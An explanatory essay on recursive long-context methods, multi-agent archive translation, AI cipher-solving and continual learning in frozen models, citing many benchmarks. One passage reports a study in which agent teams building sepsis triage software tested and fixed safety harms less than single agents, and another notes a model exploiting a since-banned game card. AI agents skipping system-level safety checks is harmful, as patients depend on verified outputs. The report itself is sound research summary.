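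By 2026 a single agent could do far more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) compares three arrangements on 166 tasks from ProgramBench. In each task, agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way, without internet access. A lone agent passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. A team of five equal agents reached a score of 60% in half the time the lone agent needed. A lead agent that could start sub-agents at any point sped up the work less but finished with the highest score. Both multi-agent arrangements used more tokens than the lone agent to reach a given score. The lone agent's final score left little room for improvement, so the main benefit of adding agents on this test was speed.

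### Treating the text as data

A lead agent that writes out every instruction in words can manage a few dozen sub-agents, but would struggle to write ten thousand separate instructions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) avoid this problem by having the model write programs that call the model. Software stores the long text as a variable, a named piece of data in a Python session, instead of putting it in the main model's context. The model receives only the text's length, its first few lines and instructions for accessing the rest.

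Suppose the text is twenty years of council minutes, and the question is which councillors changed sides on the tram line:

1. The model prints a short sample of the minutes and notices that each meeting begins with a date.
2. It writes a line of code that splits the minutes at the dates, which gives perhaps 900 meetings.
3. It writes a loop that sends each meeting to a fresh copy of the model with the request "list every councillor who spoke about the tram line, and whether they were for or against".
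4. The code collects the 900 answers in a table, and the main model still hasn't read any of them.
5. Another line of code sorts the table by name and date and prints only the councillors whose position changed.
6. The model reads that short list, checks a few entries against the original minutes and answers.

If a copy of the model receives a part that is still too long, it can split that part in the same way, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the method recursive.

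They compared this with other methods using GPT-5, whose window held 272,000 tokens, and had the cheaper GPT-5-mini answer the sub-calls. The research test required piecing together an answer from 1,000 documents. The sorting test required classifying each entry in a long list and counting the results. In the pairs test, the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries. "Compaction" means the model summarises the text each time its window fills up. The table gives scores out of 100.

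| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research (6 to 11 million) | Sorting (131,000) | Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text as data, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text as data, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Text as data, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

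GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research test because the documents didn't fit into its window. The pairs test is more informative, because GPT-5 still scored almost nothing even though the 32,000 tokens fitted easily. Compaction did no better there, but it used GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write the summaries.

Sub-calls helped most when the answer depended on nearly every line of the text. When the task was to find something, keeping the text in a file was enough. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the research test when it could search the documents as files, slightly better than the recursive method, but it scored only 4.8 on the pairs test.

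The cost was modest. With one level of sub-calls, questions on the sorting test averaged $0.43 each, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Code questions averaged $0.11, compared with $0.13. A few runs that went badly cost many times the average. Questions on the research test averaged $0.99, but having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75, so the method must have skipped much of the text. Zhang and colleagues observed that the model often used its prior knowledge to decide which parts to send to sub-calls.

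That saving depends on the material being familiar to the model. A model looking for a football club's founder can search for "founded", "established" and likely years. In an archive full of unknown terms, it wouldn't know what to search for, so it would have to read everything and would save less.

The model's choice of how to divide a problem also matters. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%, but nobody could write such hints in advance for material that no one has read.

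### An unfamiliar archive of 50 million tokens

Suppose 100 sub-agents each read 500,000 tokens of the archive and return a 2,000-token report. The lead agent then has 200,000 tokens to read, which fits in a million-token window. Each report is 250 times shorter than the text it summarizes.

LEAPS results suggest that 500,000 tokens is too much for one reader if the task involves learning patterns. If 1,000 sub-agents read 50,000 tokens each, their reports total 2 million tokens, too many for the lead agent. Twenty more agents could each merge 50 reports into one, leaving the lead agent 40,000 tokens to read. The first 1,000 agents would probably make fewer mistakes, but the compression is now 1,250 to 1, and each fact must pass through two rounds of summarising.

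A single round of reports from sub-agents would be enough to answer a question such as "what is in this archive?". Translating the archive takes more than one round, because the sub-agents have to agree on what the words mean. For example, a mining company's archive might be written in English but use hundreds of local words, such as "drenny". A pipeline with a shared glossary could translate it in three passes.

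In a glossary pass, each sub-agent lists the words it can't explain, with the lines they occur in and a guess at each meaning. For example, one finds "paid the carter two drennies" and guesses that a drenny is a coin. Another finds "three drennies burst in the frost" and guesses that it is a pipe. Ordinary code then collects every line in the archive that contains the word, which takes very little compute. Another sub-agent reads all 340 lines, including "a drenny of ale", and concludes that a drenny is a small cask and that the company paid its carters partly in ale. It records the meaning, the best evidence and a confidence level.

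In the translation pass, each sub-agent gets its portion again, with the glossary entries for the words in it, and rewrites the text in plain modern English. It flags any line where an entry doesn't fit, such as "locked the drenny in the strongbox".

In the checking pass, code groups passages that mention the same person, date or event but come from different portions. Sub-agents then compare the translations with one another and with the originals. If the ledger records a payment of ale and a letter about the same day describes a payment of lamp oil, the glossary entry should be rechecked.

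The table shows what this would cost at Fable 5.2's prices ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written) and at the median prices that Artificial Analysis lists ($2 and $10), assuming the translation is as long as the original.

| Pass | Tokens read | Tokens written | Fable 5.2 | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | 50 million | 0.2 million | $408 | $102 |
| Translation | 50 million | 50 million | $2,400 | $600 |
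| Checking | 100 million | 0.2 million | $808 | $202 |
| Total | 200 million | 50.4 million | $3,616 | $904 |

The actual cost would be higher, perhaps several times higher, because models also write out their reasoning and reprocess their context at each tool call. Even so, a person translating 2,500 words a day would need about 60 years.

Experiments support some of these steps. Both Anthropic and Zhang et al. tested dividing the reading and merging the results. The Kalamang and RASHID translation tests showed that a word list in the prompt improves translation a great deal, but those lists came from dictionaries compiled by people or from software that drew on well-documented languages. Having agents write the glossary themselves, reuse it across an archive and then compare passages remains a proposal. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole pipeline on material the model didn't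 already know.

The glossary pass also needs some familiar words to start from. The mining archive is mostly plain English, so the known words around "drenny" narrow down its meaning. If the archive were entirely in an unseen language with no translated passages, the sub-agents could learn which words occur together, but they would have no clear way to tell whether a word meant "cask" or "coin".

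### Ciphers solved in autumn 2026

Frozen models have read old coded letters that nobody could read before. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP news agency report, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to solve an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The work took six hours, and Church said he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. He then checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo says people using AI have solved most of that list since mid-September.

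The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that Church supplied a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, and that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code. Different specialists usually do those two jobs.

Church told AFP that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, likewise attributes AI's success with ciphers and mathematics to searching and testing. His example is a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes. It is less well established than Church's example, since a reader's comment under the post links to a refutation.

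Searching and testing works on a cipher because the hidden text is in a language the model knows. The model can try a key, decode the letter and check whether the result is French. A wrong key produces nonsense, which the model assigns a very low probability.

Information theory shows how strong this check is. Random letters carry about 4.7 bits of information each, while ordinary writing carries roughly 1.5, because each letter is partly predictable from those before it. Each decoded letter therefore supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence about whether the key is right. A cipher that swaps each of 26 letters for another has 26! possible keys, which is about 88 bits. So

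88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

are enough, in principle, to leave only one sensible reading. If the code instead uses 1,000 numbers for known words and syllables in random order, the key has about 8,500 bits, and the same sum gives nearly 2,700 letters. A short message in such a code may have several equally plausible readings, and no amount of persistence will choose between them. Tomokiyo says that the ciphers still on the list may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with.

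An unseen language fails this test because no key turns Kalamang into French letter by letter, since the words, word order and idioms all differ. The model can check only whether its translation reads well, and the RASHID tests showed that fluent English is weak evidence of a correct translation. The model also had an advantage with Napoleon's letter because its training data covers the subject well, including the places, armies and commanders of 1809.

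Many archives are handwritten and must be transcribed before any of this can happen. AFP reports that one French project is transcribing 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts, and that another has trained a system to transcribe 14,600 pages of Latin records from Notre-Dame. The Notre-Dame system recognises between 88% and 94% of characters. If errors fall at random, it gets a six-letter word right 0.94⁶ = 69% of the time at the better rate and 46% at the worse. The surrounding words usually reveal the error in a language the model knows, but in an unfamiliar one a misread word looks like a new word, so the glossary pass would produce many entries for words that never existed.

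### What goes missing between agents

**Sub-agents can leave out details that later turn out to be important.** A sub-agent writing a 2,000-token report has to omit nearly everything it reads, and it chooses what to omit before anyone knows what the archive is about. For example, one ledger might note that carters stopped calling at a certain shaft in March 1891, while a doctor's letter in another portion describes an illness among the miners that April. With 100 portions, two passages placed at random have only a 1% chance of reaching the same sub-agent. Each looks trivial alone, so neither is likely to appear in a report.

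The pairs test has the same structure, which is probably why summarising scored 0.1 on it. The recursive method avoids some of this loss because the original text stays available and the model can go back to it with a new question, but the model still has to generate that question.

Compression can also hurt an agent over a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports results for agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with and without compression of their context. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the natural context and by 0.50 with a compressed one. If both kinds of agent began with a 90% success rate at two steps (odds of 9 to 1), four doublings would leave them at

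- natural context: 9 × 0.64⁴ ≈ 1.5, or about 60%
- compressed context: 9 × 0.50⁴ ≈ 0.56, or about 36%

Padding the context with extra text lowered the odds of success at every length, but the odds fell no faster with length than they did with the natural context. These agents were making a chain of decisions rather than reading an archive, but the result is a reason to be careful about replacing the history of a long project with a summary.

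A majority vote among sub-agents can't correct mistakes they all make, and copies of one model may share mistakes because they have the same weights. Suppose five copies translate each passage and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, three or more are wrong on the same passage less than 1% of the time. But if half of each copy's errors are shared, so that all five fail on the same 5% of passages, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, and using 500 copies would not help.

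Mistakes that every copy of the model makes are hard to notice because the copies agree. If the mining company called any unmarried workman a "boy", every copy would read "two boys dismissed" as being about children, and none would list "boy" as a word it couldn't explain. The glossary would have no entry for it, and the translations would pass the consistency check.

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors when it wrote code. The errors spread when its sub-calls could also write code and make sub-calls of their own, and the model's score on the sorting test fell from 48.0 with one level of sub-calls to 26.0 with two. GPT-5 made fewer such errors and generally gained from extra levels. In 2025, Anthropic's testers noticed that its agents shared a different habit, consistently preferring content farms (sites that churn out articles to attract search traffic) to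 academic papers that ranked lower in the search results.

The lead agent's misunderstandings also spread to the sub-agents. In the arrangement with the highest score on ProgramBench, each sub-agent received the lead agent's instructions but not the original task, so it could not tell if the lead had misread the task. Adding models from other developers should remove some shared errors, but probably not all, because developers train on much of the same web data. None of the team experiments here combined models from different developers.

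**Checks that agents leave to each other**

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so they had to decide which goal to give up.

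A team of agents, with a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one module, built software that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Transcripts from the Mythos Preview runs showed that teams tested the finished system less often than single agents did, found the harm less often, and fixed it less often when they found it. Across all five models, a single agent's software caught about 24 points more of the cases than a team's. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points.

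Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's files, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document that the manager wrote and shared with everyone raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32.

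Of the methods tested, the shared document is the most similar to a shared glossary. It made the programmers more cautious within their own modules, but they did not test the finished system more often. A glossary might similarly make translations more uniform without leading anyone to check whether the translated archive makes sense. A pipeline would also need an agent that is responsible for the whole translation and can change any part of it.

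That analogy is loose because the experiment measured how agents chose between safety and cost, not how accurately they read. It also tested only Anthropic models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points less safe than a single agent, and the missing checks explained less of the gap. So a good result from one team on one archive wouldn't show that the same team could be trusted with another archive.

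## Can a frozen model keep learning from its own notes?

An agent that spends a day translating the mining archive will be no better at it the next day unless it saves what it learned outside its context window. Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skill during use. A frozen model can't do this by changing its weights, but the software around it can store the model's notes and add them to later prompts. How well this works depends a good deal on whether the notes record a fact or a skill.

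### Facts and skills

Suppose an agent handles deliveries for the shopkeeper on Mill Street. In its first week it finds out that lorries can't stop outside the shop after ten in the morning because of the tram works. One line of text can record this completely, and any later copy of the model that reads the line has the same information about it as the copy that wrote it.

Skill gained through practice is harder to write down. After five years, a good buyer can glance at the forecast, the school calendar and a half-empty shelf and order about the right number of sandwiches. The buyer could write "order less in bad weather" in a note, but a new employee who read it would still order badly for months.

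How much a note helps also depends on the model reading it. In the Brainfuck experiments, written advice made little difference to the weaker models, but a small library of working code helped two of them a great deal. So some skills can be stored in files, if an agent is good enough to write the files or someone else supplies them.

### Where an agent keeps its notes

Agent software commonly combines several kinds of storage:

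- **Short notes** go into every prompt. An example is "No lorries on Mill Street after 10 a.m.; details in deliveries.txt". They are always in view, so they have to be brief.
- **Longer documentation** stays on disk, and the model opens a file with a tool call when it needs one. The file on deliveries might list every supplier, its drivers' habits and what went wrong last time. It costs nothing until the model reads it.
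- **Summaries** replace the earlier part of a long session when the context window is nearly full. This is the compaction that did badly on the pairs test.

Writing a good short note is difficult. The model has to work out which information came from the current context and which was already in its weights, because a fresh copy of it will have only the latter. It also has to predict how that copy will interpret the note. Early memory features often stored trivia, and some models treated every note as relevant to the current task.

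### Could notes replace new weights?

Some people think notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. A day of work is a tiny amount of training data, and training on it tends to either change the model very little or damage its other abilities. But a model can hold a whole day's work in its context and write down the useful parts. Notes can't make the model more intelligent in general, but a new model arrives every few months and can use the old one's notes.

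Some invented figures show how long the space might last. Take a window of a million tokens and reserve half for the task in hand, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day:

500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days

An agent with room for 500,000 tokens of notes in its context could add 1,000 tokens a day for 500 days, keeping the rest in files. By then a successor model may be available, which can shorten the notes it inherits and continue the work.

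Fifty days is slightly too short for the actual pace of releases, since 75 days separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. The process also has to work more than once. Suppose the agent writes g tokens a day, a new model arrives every T days, and each successor cuts the inherited notes to a fraction c of their length. If x is the length of the notes just before a handover, it settles where

x = c·x + g·T, so x = g·T / (1 − c)

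With T at 75 days and c at one half, the notes stay under 500,000 tokens only if the agent writes no more than about 3,300 tokens a day. That seems manageable, but if every successor shortens everything equally, notes from five handovers ago are down to 1/32 of their original length. They can keep their content only if they were wordy to begin with.

Larger context windows would ease the problem. Epoch AI estimated how much experience windows of different sizes could hold if an agent recorded its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens an image. It also estimated that a text-only record of a person's reading and thinking would take about 100,000 tokens a day. The table applies both rates.

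| Context window | Screen recording | Text record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion | 231 days, day and night | 274 years |

Based on the text figures, a full year comes to roughly 36 million tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that a written record may miss tacit knowledge. But it argues that a very large context window would reduce the need for compression, and that a model could organise its notes during idle hours.

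Epoch AI also reported that context windows were growing thirtyfold each year. The leading models haven't kept up that pace. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a million tokens early in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a million now. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with ten million but didn't release it because of the cost. At Fable 5.2's prices, loading 40 million tokens would cost $320 the first time and, with the discount for text already processed, about $6.40 for every later step. An agent taking 100 steps a day would spend around $640 a day rereading its history. Accuracy also tends to fall in long prompts, as LEAPS found.

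This evidence concerns only storage. It doesn't show that an agent with 50 days of notes does its job better than one with none.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

The board game that Epoch AI uses as a benchmark was designed to test whether a frozen model can keep learning from its own notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the same five-day opening of the campaign 30 times, taking notes as they went, and only the last fifth of the games counted toward the score. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 that an expert achieved. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but they did so from the first game.

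The models' main tactical weakness was "fatigue", the game's version of damage. Each point moves a card out of the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which the deck loses one card a round anyway, plus the fatigue f:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
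| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

After dozens of games, the models still got only about half as many turns as the expert. They also explored little. Each model used a single type of deck in at least half of its practice games, although there are 32 broad types and the best might score twice as much as the worst.

Epoch AI then supplied the notes itself, using an experienced player's tactical and strategic advice. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So the models' poor notes were part of the problem, but the models also had trouble playing well with good notes, as one would expect if much of the game is skill.

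Models released since July have done much better. To separate learning from starting ability, Epoch AI compares a model's result after ten games with its result when it gets only two and has to score immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou writes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Gemini 4 Neon came out on November 18, less than five months after the July result.

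The comparison with humans is a little uncertain. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measures human learning as a player's improvement from their first two games to their last two. The players knew the early games wouldn't count, which may exaggerate their improvement. If so, the models are closer to human learners than they look. Epoch AI also now tests most models with only five runs each, so small differences between models don't mean much.

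The kind of lesson a model learns matters. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by using a card that Epoch AI has since banned. That discovery fits in one line of notes. The gains since the ban are more interesting because managing fatigue over a hundred small decisions can't be summed up so briefly.

The notes were often bad. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI says more capable models now take better notes. It also found that models differ in how much of the original record they need. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software condensed its context at 250,000 tokens instead of when the window was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with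 the earlier condensing. Playing 18 games instead of 10 made little difference, but Epoch AI stopped testing this in September, before the models that learn best came out.

Astra also learns quickly within a single session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels in unfamiliar games. That comparison covers only the levels Astra completed and doesn't measure what it could retain for the following week.

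All of these models had fixed weights while they played, so a frozen model can learn from its notes. But the improvement since July came from newer models with different weights. GPT-5.5 will presumably keep learning as little from a board game as it did in July, unless someone builds better software around it.

### A database with misleading names

One test uses a board game, and the test's publisher thinks it probably understates what models can learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) covers six kinds of work: programming, database queries, disease forecasting, sales forecasting, radio monitoring and poker. Each has a hidden structure that an agent can learn only by doing the task repeatedly. This benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, which uses invented documents.

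In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused, so using three gives 0.8 and using twelve gives 0.2. An agent that remembers the layout should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

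Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its history and again with a fresh start on every question. They then calculated how much of the available improvement the history had produced:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 0.2 out of 1 without its history and 0.5 with it would have a gain of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the prompt, usually did best. The table compares this method with a notepad that the model updates at every step and reads at the next.

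| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The Gemini difference is within the margin of error. Dedicated memory software had mixed results. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, matched the full history's performance with GPT-5.4 at the same cost. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% but cost more than three times as much.

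These results still leave some case for notes, because the tasks are short. Most consist of a few dozen problems, so the full history more or less fits in the context window. An agent fifty days into a job would have to condense its history or lose it. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was also the best system at carrying knowledge over when the task changed, though the full history was better at picking up new information between changes.

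The gains varied greatly by task. Claude Code, an agent that condenses its context automatically, captured 65.1% of the available improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% in the database task. In the disease studies, the best-ranked system learned almost nothing. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep an early wrong belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. For example, an agent that had noted "prices are in cents" might keep dividing by 100 after the format changed.

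The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026, and the results may well be out of date for the same reason as the July board game results.

A test can also fail to show learning because there was nothing to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that earlier partial solutions, evidence or procedures are useful later. If a memory system helps only on the designed sequences, the agent is probably reusing what it learned. A system that helps on both may just be giving the model more text to think with.

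### Lessons that agents ignore

Most memory systems condense experience into lessons, on the assumption that the agent will follow them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by tampering with the memory in four published systems. They used nine benchmarks, including web shopping, simulated household tasks and science questions, and models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

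Some of the systems stored raw records of earlier successes, with every observation and action. Zhao and colleagues emptied these records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. Performance generally dropped, often to the level reached with no records, so the agents were using the details.

They then tampered with the condensed lessons in similar ways, and also replaced them with strings of meaningless symbols. Performance hardly changed in most cases. One system stored only lessons, so nothing else could have distracted the model from them. Removing the lessons made its agent worse at using websites, but replacing them with symbols made it barely worse and sometimes slightly better. The agent seems to have benefited from having something in that part of the prompt, regardless of the content. Larger models did better overall but relied on the lessons no more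 than smaller ones did.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. Many lessons are too vague to act on, models favour what is immediately in front of them over retrieved text, and some benchmarks need no lessons because the weights already cover the material. The last reason limits how far the result applies to a frozen model facing something new. Ignoring a hint about a science question is harmless if the model already knows the answer. In the database task, the model doesn't know the table names, and meaningless symbols couldn't have supplied them. The notepad's 18.2% gain with Sonnet 4.6 therefore suggests that models do use notes with specific content they lack. If so, notes like "column `vrf` means verified" would be more useful than notes like "check the column names carefully".

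Keeping some raw records alongside the lessons also seems sensible. The lines from the mining archive that contain "drenny" would help a later translator more than a summary of how the translation went.

### When more notes make things worse

An instruction that an agent learns on one type of problem can hurt its performance on others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, where agents did 12 rounds of code repair with several recurring types of problem and one memory shared across them. Storing the instructions by type and retrieving only the matching ones raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with everything else held the same.

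On 27 sequences in random order, the sorted memory did 0.063 better than the shared one and 0.055 better than an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating the memory.

Memory still helped over longer periods in *SCLATE* (2026), which simulated 30 workdays with ten models. Every memory setup did better than the same agent software without memory, but no setup was best for all the models. Adding a separate memory system to the software's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 59.8% with one developer's agent software and 46.0% with another's, each using its own built-in notes, so much of what looks like a model's ability to learn comes from the code around it. *ContinualSkillBench* found that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining written skills.

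A frozen model can accumulate tools as well as notes. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* kept the weights fixed while adding tools, skills and specialist sub-agents in stages. Agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved, and the largest loss on earlier tasks, 34.7%, came after more sub-agents were added. A frozen model can apparently forget in practice, because more options give it more ways to choose wrongly.

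### Turning a document into new weights

The alternative is to make small, controlled changes to the model's weights. A July 2026 comparison tested several approaches on sequences where new subjects arrived, facts changed after the training cutoff, and agents built up experience.

| Approach | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions in the prompt | Adapts quickly to each new stage | Gets worse on later tasks |
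| Training the model to match a better-informed copy | Accumulates knowledge steadily | Struggles to replace outdated facts |
| Reinforcement learning during use | Best at replacing outdated facts | Sensitive to unreliable scores |
| Compressing the context | Cheaper to run | Little better at learning new tasks |

The prompt-based methods here kept revising one lasting set of instructions. The results suggest that a single set is a poor place to accumulate many different skills, which fits what Cheng, Du and colleagues found. The methods didn't look up each fact when they needed it, so the results don't show that a model needs new weights to handle a new fact, such as a change of prime minister.

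A weight update for a single document can be quite small. A large model's weights form tables, and a typical table W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them all, a developer leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B·A

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Researchers call this pair a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The software can attach it for one customer and remove it for the next.

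One way to fill in A and B is to let the model teach itself. The model reads the document in its prompt and answers many questions about it. Training then adjusts the adapter until the model gives similar answers without the document. For each next token y, let p(y) be the probability with the document in the prompt and q(y) the probability with only the adapter. Training reduces

Σ_y p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

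For the tram vote, the model with the newspaper report might give "31" a probability of 0.95, and the untrained adapter 0.01. That token contributes 0.95 × ln 95, or about 4.3, to the loss. Once the adapter reaches 0.90, the contribution is about 0.05. Training on questions asked from many angles matters because fine-tuning on plain statements often fails when the wording changes, as it did with the invented capitals.

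Another way is to train a second network in advance to read any document and produce A and B directly. Each new document then takes seconds, but the one-time training takes a lot of compute.

The main advantage of an adapter is that it takes up no space in the prompt. For a short document this saves little, since 10,000 tokens cost 8 cents to load into Fable 5.2 and a fraction of a cent to reuse. An adapter that covers 100 tables and stores each number in two bytes also takes about 13 megabytes, compared with perhaps 40 kilobytes for the document. Nobody can open it to correct a mistake, and adding many adapters together can bring back the interference that separate weights were meant to avoid.

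Adapters are a form of fine-tuning, which the developers of closed models often don't offer. An adapter also works only with the model it was made for. Replacing the model means remaking every adapter from the original documents, whereas the new model can read the old notes immediately.

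## Will frozen models become unusable, or only out of date?

Notes, search and adapters all add new material to a model without changing its original weights. Nobody has observed how long that keeps working, because ChatGPT is only four years old and most models are retired much sooner. The case that frozen models will become unusable therefore rests mainly on arguments, some of which support a weaker conclusion than they first seem to.

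### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for founding the field of reinforcement learning. In 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, started Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the idea behind the lab, which they call the big world hypothesis. Spelled out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

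1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can hold only an approximation.
2. Nobody can know in advance which part of the world an agent will meet.
3. An approximation that suits one part will suit another badly.
4. An agent therefore has to keep updating its approximation, and one that stops learning will fall behind.

Sutton applied the idea to jobs in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A new employee becomes useful by learning about one small part of the world, including what particular colleagues like rather than what people like on average. No training programme could teach all of that beforehand.

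A fixed memory does worse than one of the same size that is kept up to date, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a shop assistant can remember 1,000 facts, in a town with a million worth knowing. About 500 of them matter in any one month, and the 500 keep changing. If the assistant learns the 1,000 most generally useful facts and then stops, perhaps a third of each month's 500 will be among them. An assistant who keeps swapping old facts for new ones can know nearly all 500 every month.

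Two papers try to make this precise. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines an agent's goal as minimizing its average error over an endless future with limited capacity. It proposes building artificial worlds in which extra capacity always helps and the best possible agent never stops learning. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues develop a formal version of the hypothesis in which an agent's capacity may be too limited for any fixed solution to be the best one. Neither paper measures how closely our world resembles the ones it describes, where continued learning always helps.

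The main reply is that the weights are only part of the system, and a frozen model can get this month's 500 facts from a search tool, its context window or a folder of notes. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel points out that models already show something like continual learning within their context windows. Patel also suggests that a future model could fine-tune itself through a tool call, though it would then no longer be frozen. Sutton said in the interview that a system that learns continually doesn't need a separate context, because the information goes straight into the weights.

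So the argument gives good reason to think that something has to be updated, but not that it has to be the weights. Its conclusion is also about relative performance. An agent that has stopped learning could do worse than one that keeps learning and still be well worth using.

### Why employees improve

Patel (2025) makes a different argument, based on what people do at work:

1. People are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
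2. A frozen model starts every session with the same abilities, and written instructions carry over little of what a person would have learned.
3. So a frozen model can do many tasks but can't fill most jobs.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for the podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. After he had rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned either. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

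Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make only one attempt, then handing written advice to the next. No amount of advice would teach a student to play that way. In June 2025 Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

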